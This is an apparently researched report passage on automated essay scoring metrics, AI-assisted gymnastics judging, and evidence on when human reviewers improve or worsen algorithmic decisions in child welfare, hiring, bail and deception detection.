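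The way a board combines two raters' marks can also decide whether a model meets the usual limit. Doewes and colleagues trained models on ASAP, a public collection of essays on eight prompts, each marked by two people. On the third prompt, their best type of model had a QWK of 0.68 when its target was the average of the two marks or the higher one, and 0.70 when its target was their sum. Only the sum meets the limit, though the essays and raters were the same. The average probably does worse because of rounding, since a 2 and a 3 add up to 5, but their average has to become either 2 or 3. Doewes and colleagues attribute the difference to the sum's longer scale, but a longer scale alone wouldn't raise QWK, because doubling every mark leaves it unchanged.

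On another prompt, they kept exact agreement at 66% and changed only which marks the model and the raters agreed on. QWK fell from 0.77 to 0.60 when most of the agreement was on a middling mark, and rose to 0.86 when they moved that agreement to the end of the scale. They recommend looking at the full table of human and machine marks. They also found that kappa with linear weights was less sensitive to the scale, although a board that adopted it would need a new limit, because 0.70 was meant for the quadratic version.

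None of these measures depends on the pass mark, so a board that uses a machine to award certificates should also count how often the machine and the raters differ on whether a candidate passes.

### The highest QWK a machine could reach

Rater error limits the QWK that even a perfect machine could reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculated that limit for the most common kind of test, in which two people mark every essay and researchers compare the machine's marks with the average of the two human marks.

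Uto treats each mark as the essay's true score plus the rater's error. The true score is the average mark the essay would get from the whole population of raters, so it is their consensus, not a quality they might all have missed. Uto assumes that the errors average zero, don't depend on the true score, and are unrelated between raters.

The reliability of a set of marks is the share of its variance that comes from true scores. For a single rater this is T / (T + E), where T is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of one rater's errors. Averaging two raters' marks halves the error variance, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + E/2).

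Suppose a machine always gives the true score. Its marks will still differ from the raters' average whenever the two raters' errors don't cancel out. The covariance between the machine's marks and that average is T, because the errors are unrelated to the true scores. Dividing T by the two standard deviations gives a correlation equal to the square root of the average's reliability. If the machine's marks also have the same mean and spread as the raters' average, QWK is almost identical to the correlation. Uto calls this value the theoretical ceiling.

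A machine that makes errors as large as a single rater's does worse, because its errors add E to the variance of its marks. The same calculation then gives the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the average's reliability. Uto calls this the human-like ceiling, although a machine with smaller errors can exceed it.

If the variance of true scores is three times that of rater errors, a single rater's reliability is 3 / 4 = 0.75 and the reliability of two raters' average is 3 / 3.5 = 0.857. The theoretical ceiling is √0.857 = 0.93, and the human-like ceiling is √(0.75 × 0.857) = 0.80. Two raters compared with each other reach only 0.75. That last figure is far too low to serve as the limit on what a machine could achieve, though researchers have often used it that way. It comes from comparing two error-prone marks, whereas the machine is compared with an average in which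 some of the error has cancelled out.

Uto checked the formula by simulating 1,000 essays on a scale from 0 to 10. When rater errors had a standard deviation of 2, two simulated raters had a QWK of 0.68 with each other, below the usual minimum. The true scores had a QWK of 0.89 with the raters' average, close to the 0.90 that the formula predicted.

Uto then calculated the ceilings for ASAP and for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, each marked separately on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. BERT is an older language model that researchers train further on marked essays. NPCR and MTAA are stronger systems that other researchers had tested.

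| Average QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT-based model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger system | 0.817 (NPCR) | 0.685 (MTAA) |

NPCR exceeded the human-like ceiling on five of the eight ASAP prompts, and MTAA did so on all six ELLIPSE traits. These comparisons are approximate because the studies of the two systems used slightly different target scores or split the essays differently. No system reached the theoretical ceiling on any prompt or trait.

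These results also show that a fixed limit of 0.70 can be badly suited to a task. MTAA's average of 0.685 is below the limit, although a single human rater would be expected to get only 0.577. On the second ASAP prompt, the BERT-based model's 0.698 rounds up to 0.70, although a single rater would be expected to get 0.855. The limit on the drop from human agreement would reject the BERT-based model, but a board that checked only for 0.70 would accept it and reject MTAA.

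Matching a single rater may not be enough if a board uses two. In Uto's model, a machine as reliable as the average of two raters would have a QWK equal to that average's reliability, which is about 0.86 for ASAP and 0.67 for ELLIPSE. NPCR scores below this on ASAP, and MTAA scores just above it on ELLIPSE. On these figures, the better systems can replace one marker on many tasks, but whether they can replace a pair depends on how much the pair disagree.

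### Graders built on language models

A testing organisation can train a language model on its own marked essays, or give a general model such as a chatbot the marking criteria and perhaps a few examples. Uto reported in April 2026 that the specially trained models still tended to do better when they had plenty of marked essays to learn from. Most of the studies Uto cites for this are from 2024 or earlier, and general models have improved greatly since, so the comparison may be out of date.

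LanguageCert, which runs English tests, chose a specially trained grader. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025) describe it in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*. The grader combines BERT with measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and readability. They did not use a generative model because they wanted interpretable features and marks that would not drift or vary without explanation.

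They compared the grader with LanguageCert's final human marks for 2,394 candidates, each of whom wrote two pieces. The rank correlation between the total scores was 0.87 for both tasks. The marks differed by more than LanguageCert's quality-control threshold on only about 1.5% of scripts. They describe this as well below the usual rate between human markers.

The machine's marks were less spread out than the human ones. For the first task, they ran from 4 to 28 out of 32, while the human marks ran from 1 to 32. So at least one candidate got full marks from the human raters and at least four points fewer from the machine. Some narrowing is right, because part of the spread in human marks is rater error, but it lowers the strongest candidates' marks and raises the weakest candidates' marks. This would have little effect on whether the machine meets the acceptance rules, because the SMD for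 this task is only about 0.08 and the difference in spread lowers QWK by less than 2%.

Coniam and colleagues do not treat these results as sufficient evidence for machine scoring. They plan a second study comparing the machine with several independent raters, and a third checking whether it scores different groups of candidates fairly.

### Does matching the raters justify removing them?

In many examinations, a single trained rater is allowed to mark an essay. If a machine agrees with trained raters as well as they agree with each other, then replacing the rater with the machine, it seems, could not make the marks worse. By this argument, the machine should be allowed to decide alone, at least where the law doesn't require human oversight.

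Besides a high QWK, the argument depends on four assumptions, each of which can be false: that the raters' marks are a fair standard, that good agreement on average means good agreement for every group, that errors of the same size do the same harm whoever makes them, and that students will keep writing as they did when the board ran its test.

Raters can agree with each other and all be wrong in the same way. Zhang's list of common rater errors includes the halo effect, where one good feature improves a rater's impression of the whole essay, and stereotypes about groups of students. If most raters give too much credit for long words, a machine that learns from their marks will do the same, and it will get a higher QWK than a machine that marks fairly. In Uto's model, a bias that every rater shares becomes part of the "true score", because the true score is only the raters' average. Uto also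 warns that if raters err in the same direction, averaging their marks removes less error than the model assumes, so the real ceiling may be lower. To detect a shared bias, boards need outside evidence, such as how well the marks predict grades on later courses.

Good average results can hide bad results for a small group. Suppose a machine marks 900 students 0.02 standard deviations too high and another 100 students 0.18 too low. The overall SMD is zero. In *Machines Imitating Humans*, Nesbitt and Quesen recommend calculating agreement and the SMD separately for each group, with a limit such as 0.10. They also recommend collecting extra essays from small groups, which narrows the margin of error. If human and machine marks have a correlation of 0.8, the SMD for 100 essays has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, which is too wide to tell a fair machine from one at the limit. With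 1,000 essays, the margin is about 0.04. But if the raters are biased against a group, a machine that agrees with them will still pass this check, as Nesbitt and Quesen point out.

A machine's errors can also be harder to escape than a person's, even if they are no larger. If a machine undervalues essays that open with an anecdote, a student who likes to write that way will lose marks on every essay and at every resit. Human raters would differ, and some would like the anecdote. Adding a second human rater halves the variance of random rater error, whereas running the same machine again does not reduce its bias against anecdotes.

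Students may also change how they write once they know that a machine will mark their work. Zhang describes a 2001 experiment in which Powers and colleagues tried to trick an early version of e-rater. E-rater gave its highest mark to an essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it their lowest. ETS fixed that weakness, but Zhang thought that sophisticated words and long memorised passages might still raise a student's mark, and noted that they sometimes work on human raters too. An ordinary agreement study can't detect this problem, because the students in it usually have no reason to try to fool a machine. LanguageCert screens out scripts with unusually high repetition, but that only deals with a trick that is already known.

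Some of these objections hold machines to a higher standard than people, which can leave students with worse marking. Two ELLIPSE raters have a QWK of only 0.50 with each other. If a board refuses to use a system like MTAA because it may have learned the raters' biases, students will get marks from the raters themselves, with the same biases and more random error.

This argument is convincing about shared bias, since a machine that merely copies the raters' bias leaves students no worse off. It is less convincing about a machine that marks one group more harshly than the raters did, repeats the same error on every script, or rewards a trick that no person would fall for, because the switch to machine marking causes these harms. A board should therefore compare the machine with the marking it would replace, group by group, and include essays by people trying to trick it. LanguageCert double-marks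 each task and averages the marks, so a machine that only matched one of its examiners would be worse than the current marking.

### Gymnastics: angles and artistry

Cameras can measure only part of what a gymnastics score covers. One panel of judges, the D jury, decides which elements a gymnast has performed and their difficulty value. Other judges deduct points for poor execution and, on the floor, also consider artistry. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG), now called World Gymnastics, has developed the Judging Support System (JSS) with Fujitsu to help with the measurable part.

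Four cameras film most apparatus, and eight film the floor exercise. OA Sport's *Tecnologia, intelligenza artificiale e JSS* (2026) describes how software locates the gymnast's joints in the images, turns them into coordinates and links them into a digital skeleton. It uses the skeleton to calculate measurements such as the angle of the hips and knees or the width of a split. It then identifies each element as a combination of simpler motions and compares the measurements with the sport's rules. The analysis takes 10 to 15 seconds, according to EssentiallySports' *World Gymnastics President Makes Alarming AI Statement*.

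FIG's *Element Recognition Criteria* describes the system's angles as more accurate than the human eye. This is plausible, since no judge can tell 44 degrees from 45 at full speed. But EssentiallySports reported a comparison with laboratory motion-capture equipment in which the system measured the maximum split angles of nine college gymnasts an average of 1.1 degrees too wide. An error of that size matters only when an angle is close to a scoring limit, and gymnastics has many such limits. Under FIG's *MAG NLT#01* (2025), a newsletter on the men's rules, a gymnast holding a V-sit loses 0.1 if his legs are up to 15 degrees short of vertical, loses 0.3 if they are up to 30 degrees short, and gets no credit for the element beyond that.

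Recognising elements is harder than measuring angles. R&D World reported in August 2024 that the system identified elements with 90% accuracy compared with human judges. A men's routine now counts eight elements. If the system's disagreements with the judges were independent, it would agree with them on all eight in 43% of routines (0.9⁸). Some of those disagreements may have been the judges' mistakes, and the system may have improved since, but a 10% disagreement rate per element would be a weak basis for letting it decide alone.

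FIG is also rewriting its rules in terms that cameras can check. Under FIG's *MAG NLT#03* (2025), a double forward somersault in the piked position gets full value only if the knees bend no more than 45 degrees until a set point in the second somersault, and the detailed specification is in JSS. As with baseball's strike zone, something that used to be a judgement now has a physical definition, so the system can be right or wrong about it. According to the same newsletter, the current Code of Points (2025–2028) also changed what judges should do when they are unsure. They used to give the gymnast the benefit of the doubt, but now they withhold recognition and leave the coach to make an inquiry, so uncertain calls are more likely to go against the gymnast.

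Several gymnasts complained about such calls at the world championships in Rotterdam in October 2026. Judges downgraded one of Canadian Ellie Black's vaults by 0.6 points because they did not accept her body position as straight. She said that officials were using Fujitsu's system to measure hip angles, and that a better-looking version of a vault she had performed at the Paris Olympics no longer counted, according to EssentiallySports' *10-Time World Team Gymnast Leaves Frustrated After Judging Takes Away Medal* (2026). Judges had made the same downgrade in qualifying, where she averaged 13.933 over two vaults. An extra 0.6 on one of them would have raised her average to 14.233. AP's *Newly minted all-around champ Skye Blakely adds two more medals* reports that an average of 14.166 was enough for bronze in the final, so a downgrade of this size could decide a medal.

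Black thought the judges should have credited the straight position and deducted points for form. Her suggestion would also reduce the effect of measurement errors. When a gymnast loses 0.6 for crossing a limit, an error of one degree can decide a medal. If the deduction grew gradually with the angle, the same error would change the score very little.

In the men's final, judges cut the difficulty value of the same vault from 5.6 to 5.2 for both Carlos Yulo of the Philippines and Harry Hepworth of Britain. Bermudez, in *AI-Assisted Gymnastics Judging Could Be Coming to LA 2028 Olympics*, quotes both of them blaming AI. Hepworth said he had bent his legs to prepare for a safe landing and that the system had treated this as a tuck. Yulo would have missed a medal even with the full 0.4 restored, because he scored 13.833 and the bronze medallist scored 14.366, according to SunStar's *Yulo finishes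 7th in vault, misses second medal chance* (2026).

Officially, people made all of these decisions. As of late 2026, FIG lets JSS identify elements and supply measurements, but judges remain responsible for the scores. Under the December 2025 men's newsletter, the D jury should decide according to "gymnastics sense" and the interests of the sport. That leaves judges some freedom, but a judge with a reading of 46 degrees and a written limit of 45 has little reason to use it. A separate tool called Real Time Judging gives execution judges a quick way to enter their deductions, according to OA Sport, and produces no AI score.

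FIG's president, Morinari Watanabe, told The Athletic that his dream was "no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores", though he accepted that people would still have to write the rules and deal with exceptional situations. The federation is in talks about using AI-assisted judging at the 2028 Olympics. One obstacle, according to Kommersant's *По телам их узнаете их*, is that the Swiss company Omega has exclusive rights to Olympic timing and scoring until 2032.

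Artistry would be a problem even without that contract. The women's floor exercise rewards choreography, expression and musical interpretation, and most of the people Allen, Fenton and Parry interviewed for *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring system implementation* believed that the system could not judge artistry. A camera could detect some of what the rules call artistry, such as whether a male gymnast crosses a corner of the floor with simple steps, which brings a small deduction. But measuring angles doesn't show whether a routine suits its music. Fujitsu could train a model on judges' past marks for artistry, but could test it only by checking its agreement with judges, as exam boards do with essays. Disagreement among the judges would limit how well the model could do, and any taste they shared would count as correct.

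Another difficulty is that an algorithm may not be able to handle a new trick (Standaert, *AI is coming to Olympic judging*, 2026). Snowboarding judges often value new tricks highly. At the 2025 X Games, organisers had an AI system score the snowboard SuperPipe from video while human judges scored it as usual. The AI's scores did not affect results or medals, and nobody has published a comparison with the judges' scores. Figure skating is also moving cautiously. The International Skating Union has been testing six cameras that measure jumps and spins, and its director general told Reuters that the data would first support the judges and might later become part of the scoring system (Malay Mail, *Figure skating brings in AI to track jumps, spins amid judging controversies*, 2026).

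## When a human override makes a score more accurate

When a gymnastics judge or anyone else overrides an automated score, they may correct a mistake or introduce one. Human review therefore improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. This is harder when the automated system is more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to correct.

### How selective a reviewer must be

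Suppose a machine makes right-or-wrong rulings and a person reviews them all. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the reviewer's correction rate and f the false-override rate. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the machine's errors and turns a share f of its right rulings into errors, so the error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is less than e, which simplifies to

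d·e > f(1 − e)

The left side is the share of all rulings that the reviewer changes from wrong to right, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from right to wrong. So more than half of the reviewer's overrides have to be right.

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong rulings and changes 2% of the right ones to wrong. If the machine gets 100 rulings in 1,000 wrong, the reviewer corrects 50 of them and introduces 18 new errors among the other 900, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%. If a better machine gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 5 and introduces about 20 new errors, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%. This reviewer improves accuracy only when the machine's error rate is above about 3.8%.

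| Machine's error rate | Right rulings for each wrong one | Error rate after review (d = 50%, f = 2%) | Highest f at which review breaks even (d = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2.0% | 0.05% |

A reviewer can adapt to a better machine by intervening less often. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they intervene. Under the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, the reviewer in the example intervenes about as readily as they should for a machine with a 10% error rate. With a 1% error rate, the same person should intervene only when a ruling looks badly wrong. They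 would then correct about 11% of the errors, wrongly overturn about one in 1,800 right rulings, and reduce the error rate slightly, from 1% to 0.94%.

If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer 8%, a reviewer who judges every case independently and always overrides the machine's score with their own will raise the final error rate to 8%. To make fewer errors than either would alone, the reviewer has to recognise the cases where their own judgement is better than the machine's, which is a different skill from judging the cases.

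The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. An airline might accept a reviewer who wrongly fails several good pilots for each bad one they catch, so it would have to weight the two sides of the inequality by the harm each kind of mistake does. Marks on a scale also need a different calculation, because the size of each change matters. An examiner who moves one essay four points towards the reference standard and two others one point away from it has reduced the total error by two points, even though two of the three overrides were wrong.

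### Gross faults and boundary cases

The correction rate depends on the kind of mistake as well as on the reviewer. If a line-calling system calls a ball in when it landed half a metre out, almost anyone watching can correct the call, and they would hardly ever overturn a right call on a ball that far from the line. So d is close to 100% and f is close to zero, which satisfies the condition even if such mistakes are very rare.

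If a ball lands 2 mm out, a tracking system with a mean error of 3.6 mm gets the call wrong about 33% of the time. To improve accuracy, a reviewer would have to reverse its wrong calls at more than twice the rate of its right ones. A person who can't see a 2 mm gap would reverse both at about the same rate. Reversing both at the same rate makes the results worse whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

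This is awkward because boundary cases are where an accurate machine makes most of its mistakes and where contestants most want a person to check. A human reviewer is more useful when someone has switched the system off, a camera has lost track of the ball, or an essay file contains another student's work. A gymnastics judge has little reason to replace a measured angle of 46 degrees with an estimate by eye, but good reason to step in if the software has mistaken one element for another.

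Improving a machine may also make its reviewers less effective. If engineers remove the obvious faults first, the remaining errors will be harder for people to see, so d falls along with e. The table above keeps d at 50%, so it probably overstates how well people review very accurate machines.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for an override in 1954. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Even if the formula is excellent on average, anyone sensible would drop this prediction, because the formula has no data on the broken leg.

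Meehl's broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact is easy to verify and nearly settles the question. Most facts that tempt people to make exceptions are weaker. Suppose a formula gets 100 cases in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer finds a fact as decisive as a broken leg in 20 of those 100. Overriding those 20 cuts the errors to 80. If the reviewer also overrides 60 other cases because of irrelevant details, the formula will have been right in about 55 of them. Those overrides correct about 5 errors and add about 55, which brings the total to about 130. The 20 good overrides were worth making, but the total is still higher than the 100 errors the formula would have made alone.

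Grove and colleagues compared formulas with unaided human judgement in a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) reports that the formulas were 10% more accurate on average, although people did better in a few of the studies. A reviewer therefore needs a better reason to override a score than disagreeing with it. The finding is compatible with Meehl's argument for exceptions, since a person who is less accurate on average can still have information the formula lacks, such as knowing about a broken leg.

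People also seem to misjudge how much their own information is worth. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026), a study of tennis officials, cites a finding by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) that decision makers may adjust the weight they give to advice too little as the value of their private information changes. They would then defer too much to the machine when they have important information it lacks, such as news of a broken leg, and too little when they have none.

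The facts that justify an override change as machines improve. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, give the example of a traveller who claims to be planning to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport. A person may know that the Underground doesn't go there, but the software they were testing only analysed features such as word categories and parts of speech. A current language model can catch that mistake. A reviewer's advantage now comes more from facts the machine was never given, such as what a caller said on the telephone or that a fire alarm interrupted an exam.

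### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation. An examiner makes an omission error by passing a copied essay because the plagiarism software raised no alert, and a commission error by penalising an honest student because of a false alert.

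People can also distrust an algorithm without good reason, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. They may stop following it after they see it make mistakes, even when it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to gain some control over an algorithm's output.

Automation bias lowers the correction rate and distrust raises the false-override rate, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. Warning reviewers not to trust the machine may lead them to catch more of its errors but also to reverse more of its correct rulings. If the machine has a 1% error rate, a one-percentage-point rise in the false-override rate cancels out a 99-point rise in the correction rate.

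Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum describe it, people who oversee an AI system should remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much, known as automation bias, and override its decisions when necessary. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that adding a person does not guarantee better outcomes and is unlikely on its own to prevent harmful ones.

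Even experts miss many errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the drafts. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the mistakes and were about as likely to notice an omission as a false statement. If 5% of drafts contain an error and physicians catch 30% of these, review does more harm than good once they spoil more than about 1.6% of the good drafts. Staying below that limit may be easy with messages, because most edits to a good draft are harmless. It would be harder with pass-or-fail rulings, where changing a right answer always makes it wrong.

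De-Arteaga and colleagues write that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on a system, while accountability for the decision reduces automation bias. But Almog and colleagues describe experiments by Almog in 2025 in which people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, and performed worse when their reliance on AI was visible to an evaluator. A reviewer may therefore override a score to look independent, whether or not the score is right.

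### Child-welfare workers with the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how trained workers respond to wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that uses administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Part of the score estimates the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. If that part reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

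Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the program sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked whether workers' decisions followed the score on the screen or the recalculated one. Their sample of 11,802 reports left out cases that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those.

Workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the scores shown on the screen. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Social workers then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Even when the removal score on the screen was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate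 a high-risk case as when the program flagged it correctly.

Workers had less success with scores that were too high. At the top of the scale, they investigated these cases less often than others with the same displayed score, but elsewhere there was no clear reduction. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Both groups caught errors in one direction more readily than in the other, so an average correction rate could hide a bias.

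The override condition is hard to apply to the hotline figures. Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the program flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those that it flagged only because of the fault. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong flags and under 34% of the right ones. Those two rates would be much too close together for someone checking line calls. But a hotline worker who rejects a correct flag hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the program's score covers only part of what they have to consider. For example, a family may have a worrying history, but the call may concern something trivial.

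The study is good evidence that experienced people can compensate for a serious fault in a scoring system, but weaker evidence that they noticed the fault. A worker who paid attention to the caller could have made the right decision without suspecting the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also did not measure whether children would have been better off if the county had always followed the correct score.

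### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Managers in a hiring study had no such success. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test covered technical skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work, and rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

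The firms' main problem was that workers left quickly. The median worker stayed 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. After a firm introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at what happened when managers went against the ratings. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. The 445 managers made 91,000 hires after testing began, and on average they made 22% of the possible exceptions. Some managers made far more exceptions than others at the same site.

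Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something important, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the manager's hires stayed about 6% less time, after adjustments for location, local unemployment and the mix of applicants. A firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would have kept its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

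Hoffman and colleagues also followed applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month. Greens stayed roughly 14% longer, and yellows roughly 12% longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too noisy to be sure of. The data included output per hour for some of the firms, and the researchers found no sign that managers had traded longer service for higher productivity.

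The data did not show job offers, so if a green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looked like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. Hoffman and colleagues got similar results when they kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such false exceptions should have been less common. The firms also did not assign managers' exception rates at random, so some unmeasured difference between managers might explain part of the result. And the finding doesn't imply that every exception was bad. A few may have rested on important facts that the test missed, even if many did not.

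### Why the two results differ

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether workers could cope when a program calculated its scores wrongly, while Hoffman and colleagues asked whether managers could improve on scores that, as far as anyone knew, the software had calculated correctly. The same person could catch miscalculated scores and still fail to improve on correctly calculated ones. A hiring manager might well have noticed if a bug had rated an experienced, well-qualified applicant red, and the hotline workers might have judged ordinary cases less accurately than the correct score did.

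Whether an override improves a score also depends on the kind of error. In Allegheny County, workers could find the correct information in the records or hear it from the caller. When a correctly calculated hiring test gives a green rating to somebody who quits after a month, the application may contain nothing that would have revealed the problem. A manager who searches for such errors can easily be misled by a good interview or a shared hobby.

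The managers may also have had less reason to choose well. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues could not tell whether a bad exception came from a personal preference or an honest misjudgement, but either would have the same effect on the firm.

Experience of making decisions without a score probably doesn't explain the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the hotline workers coped well partly because they had learned to make decisions before the score existed. But the firms in the hiring study had also relied on managers' judgement before they introduced the test. Such experience may help people work around a faulty score, but it doesn't ensure that they can improve on a sound one.

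### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Research on bail decisions comes closer to measuring the quality of the overrides. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case is over. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a city where judges must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and past convictions and recommends release or detention. Between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases and overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those for detention.

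Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct among those released, even without any skill at choosing them. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this from judges who released almost everybody with similar scores, because cases reached judges more or less at random within a shift.

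On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's decisions would have at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted these judges' decisions from the algorithm's data, and the judges also did better than that model. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when they set bail, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After another judge's defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they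 became more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.

This is good evidence that broken legs exist and that most judges in this city were poor at finding them. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best ones and let only them override the algorithm. The algorithm was also a simple points system, and judges' overrides would have to be more accurate to improve on a better one.

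Judges follow or reject recommendations partly for reasons other than what they believe about the risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with the recommendation reducing the blame a judge could face for leniency, since a judge who releases someone against advice takes all the blame if it goes wrong.

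Elections can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates changed little. So when reviewers start overriding fewer scores, an organisation can't assume that either the reviewers or the machine has become more accurate.

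### When the machine is better than its reviewer

An experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere shows how badly people can do when they are free to override a score. They collected 1,640 short written statements from people about their plans for the coming week. Some described their real plans, while others pretended that somebody else's plans were their own. A classifier trained on 80% of the statements told truth from lies with 69% accuracy on the rest. People who read those statements without its help were right 50% of the time.

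Other participants saw the classifier's verdict as a position on a slider from truthful to deceptive. One group could move the slider anywhere, and the other could move it only 10 points either way on a 100-point scale. About three people judged each statement in each condition, and Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged their answers.

Their counts make it possible to work out both override rates.

| | Free to overrule | Limited to 10 points |
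|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong, people corrected it | 51 of 95 (54%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |
| Classifier right, people reversed it | 114 of 215 (53%) | 28 of 221 (13%) |
| Correction rate needed to break even | 120% | 28% |
| Final accuracy | 49% | 67% |

Kleinberg and Verschuere report 51% accuracy for the first group, slightly more than their counts imply, but neither figure is better than chance. People in this group reversed right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, so their overrides gave no information about whether the classifier had made a mistake. They reversed more than half of its right verdicts, so they would have been less accurate than the classifier even if they had corrected all its errors.

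The 10-point limit prevented most of the damage, because people could reverse a verdict only when the classifier's confidence was already low. Their reversals still introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. Sending people only the low-confidence cases might not help, since cases that are hard for a classifier may be just as hard for a person. On the 180 statements where the classifier's confidence was lowest, it was 62% accurate, compared with 55% for the people who could overrule it.

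People failed here mainly because they tend to believe what others tell them. With free overrides, they recognised 76% of the true statements but only 25% of the lies, while the classifier recognised 60% of the true statements and 76% of the lies. They had no special training and knew nothing about the writers, so they had few chances to notice a decisive fact that the classifier lacked. The experiment is a good reason to be wary of giving unrestricted overrides to people who are bad at the task, but it provides little evidence about expert reviewers.

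A human reviewer may not make a score much more accurate, even when people and machines are equally accurate and make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues compared COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, with the combined guesses of 20 online workers about each of 1,000 defendants. Both were correct for 49.0% of defendants and both were wrong for 18.9%. Only the people were correct for 15.9%, and only COMPAS was correct for 16.2%.

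Replacing every COMPAS score with the human one would therefore correct 159 predictions and make 162 correct ones wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right about 81% of defendants, compared with about 65% for either alone. These different mistakes are useful only if something in the case shows which score is wrong, and Tan and colleagues found no reliable way to tell. Defendants whom only COMPAS got right looked much like those whom only people got right, and models that combined the two scores barely improved the predictions.

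### When people add something

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of such experiments, found the same pattern across many tasks. It combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

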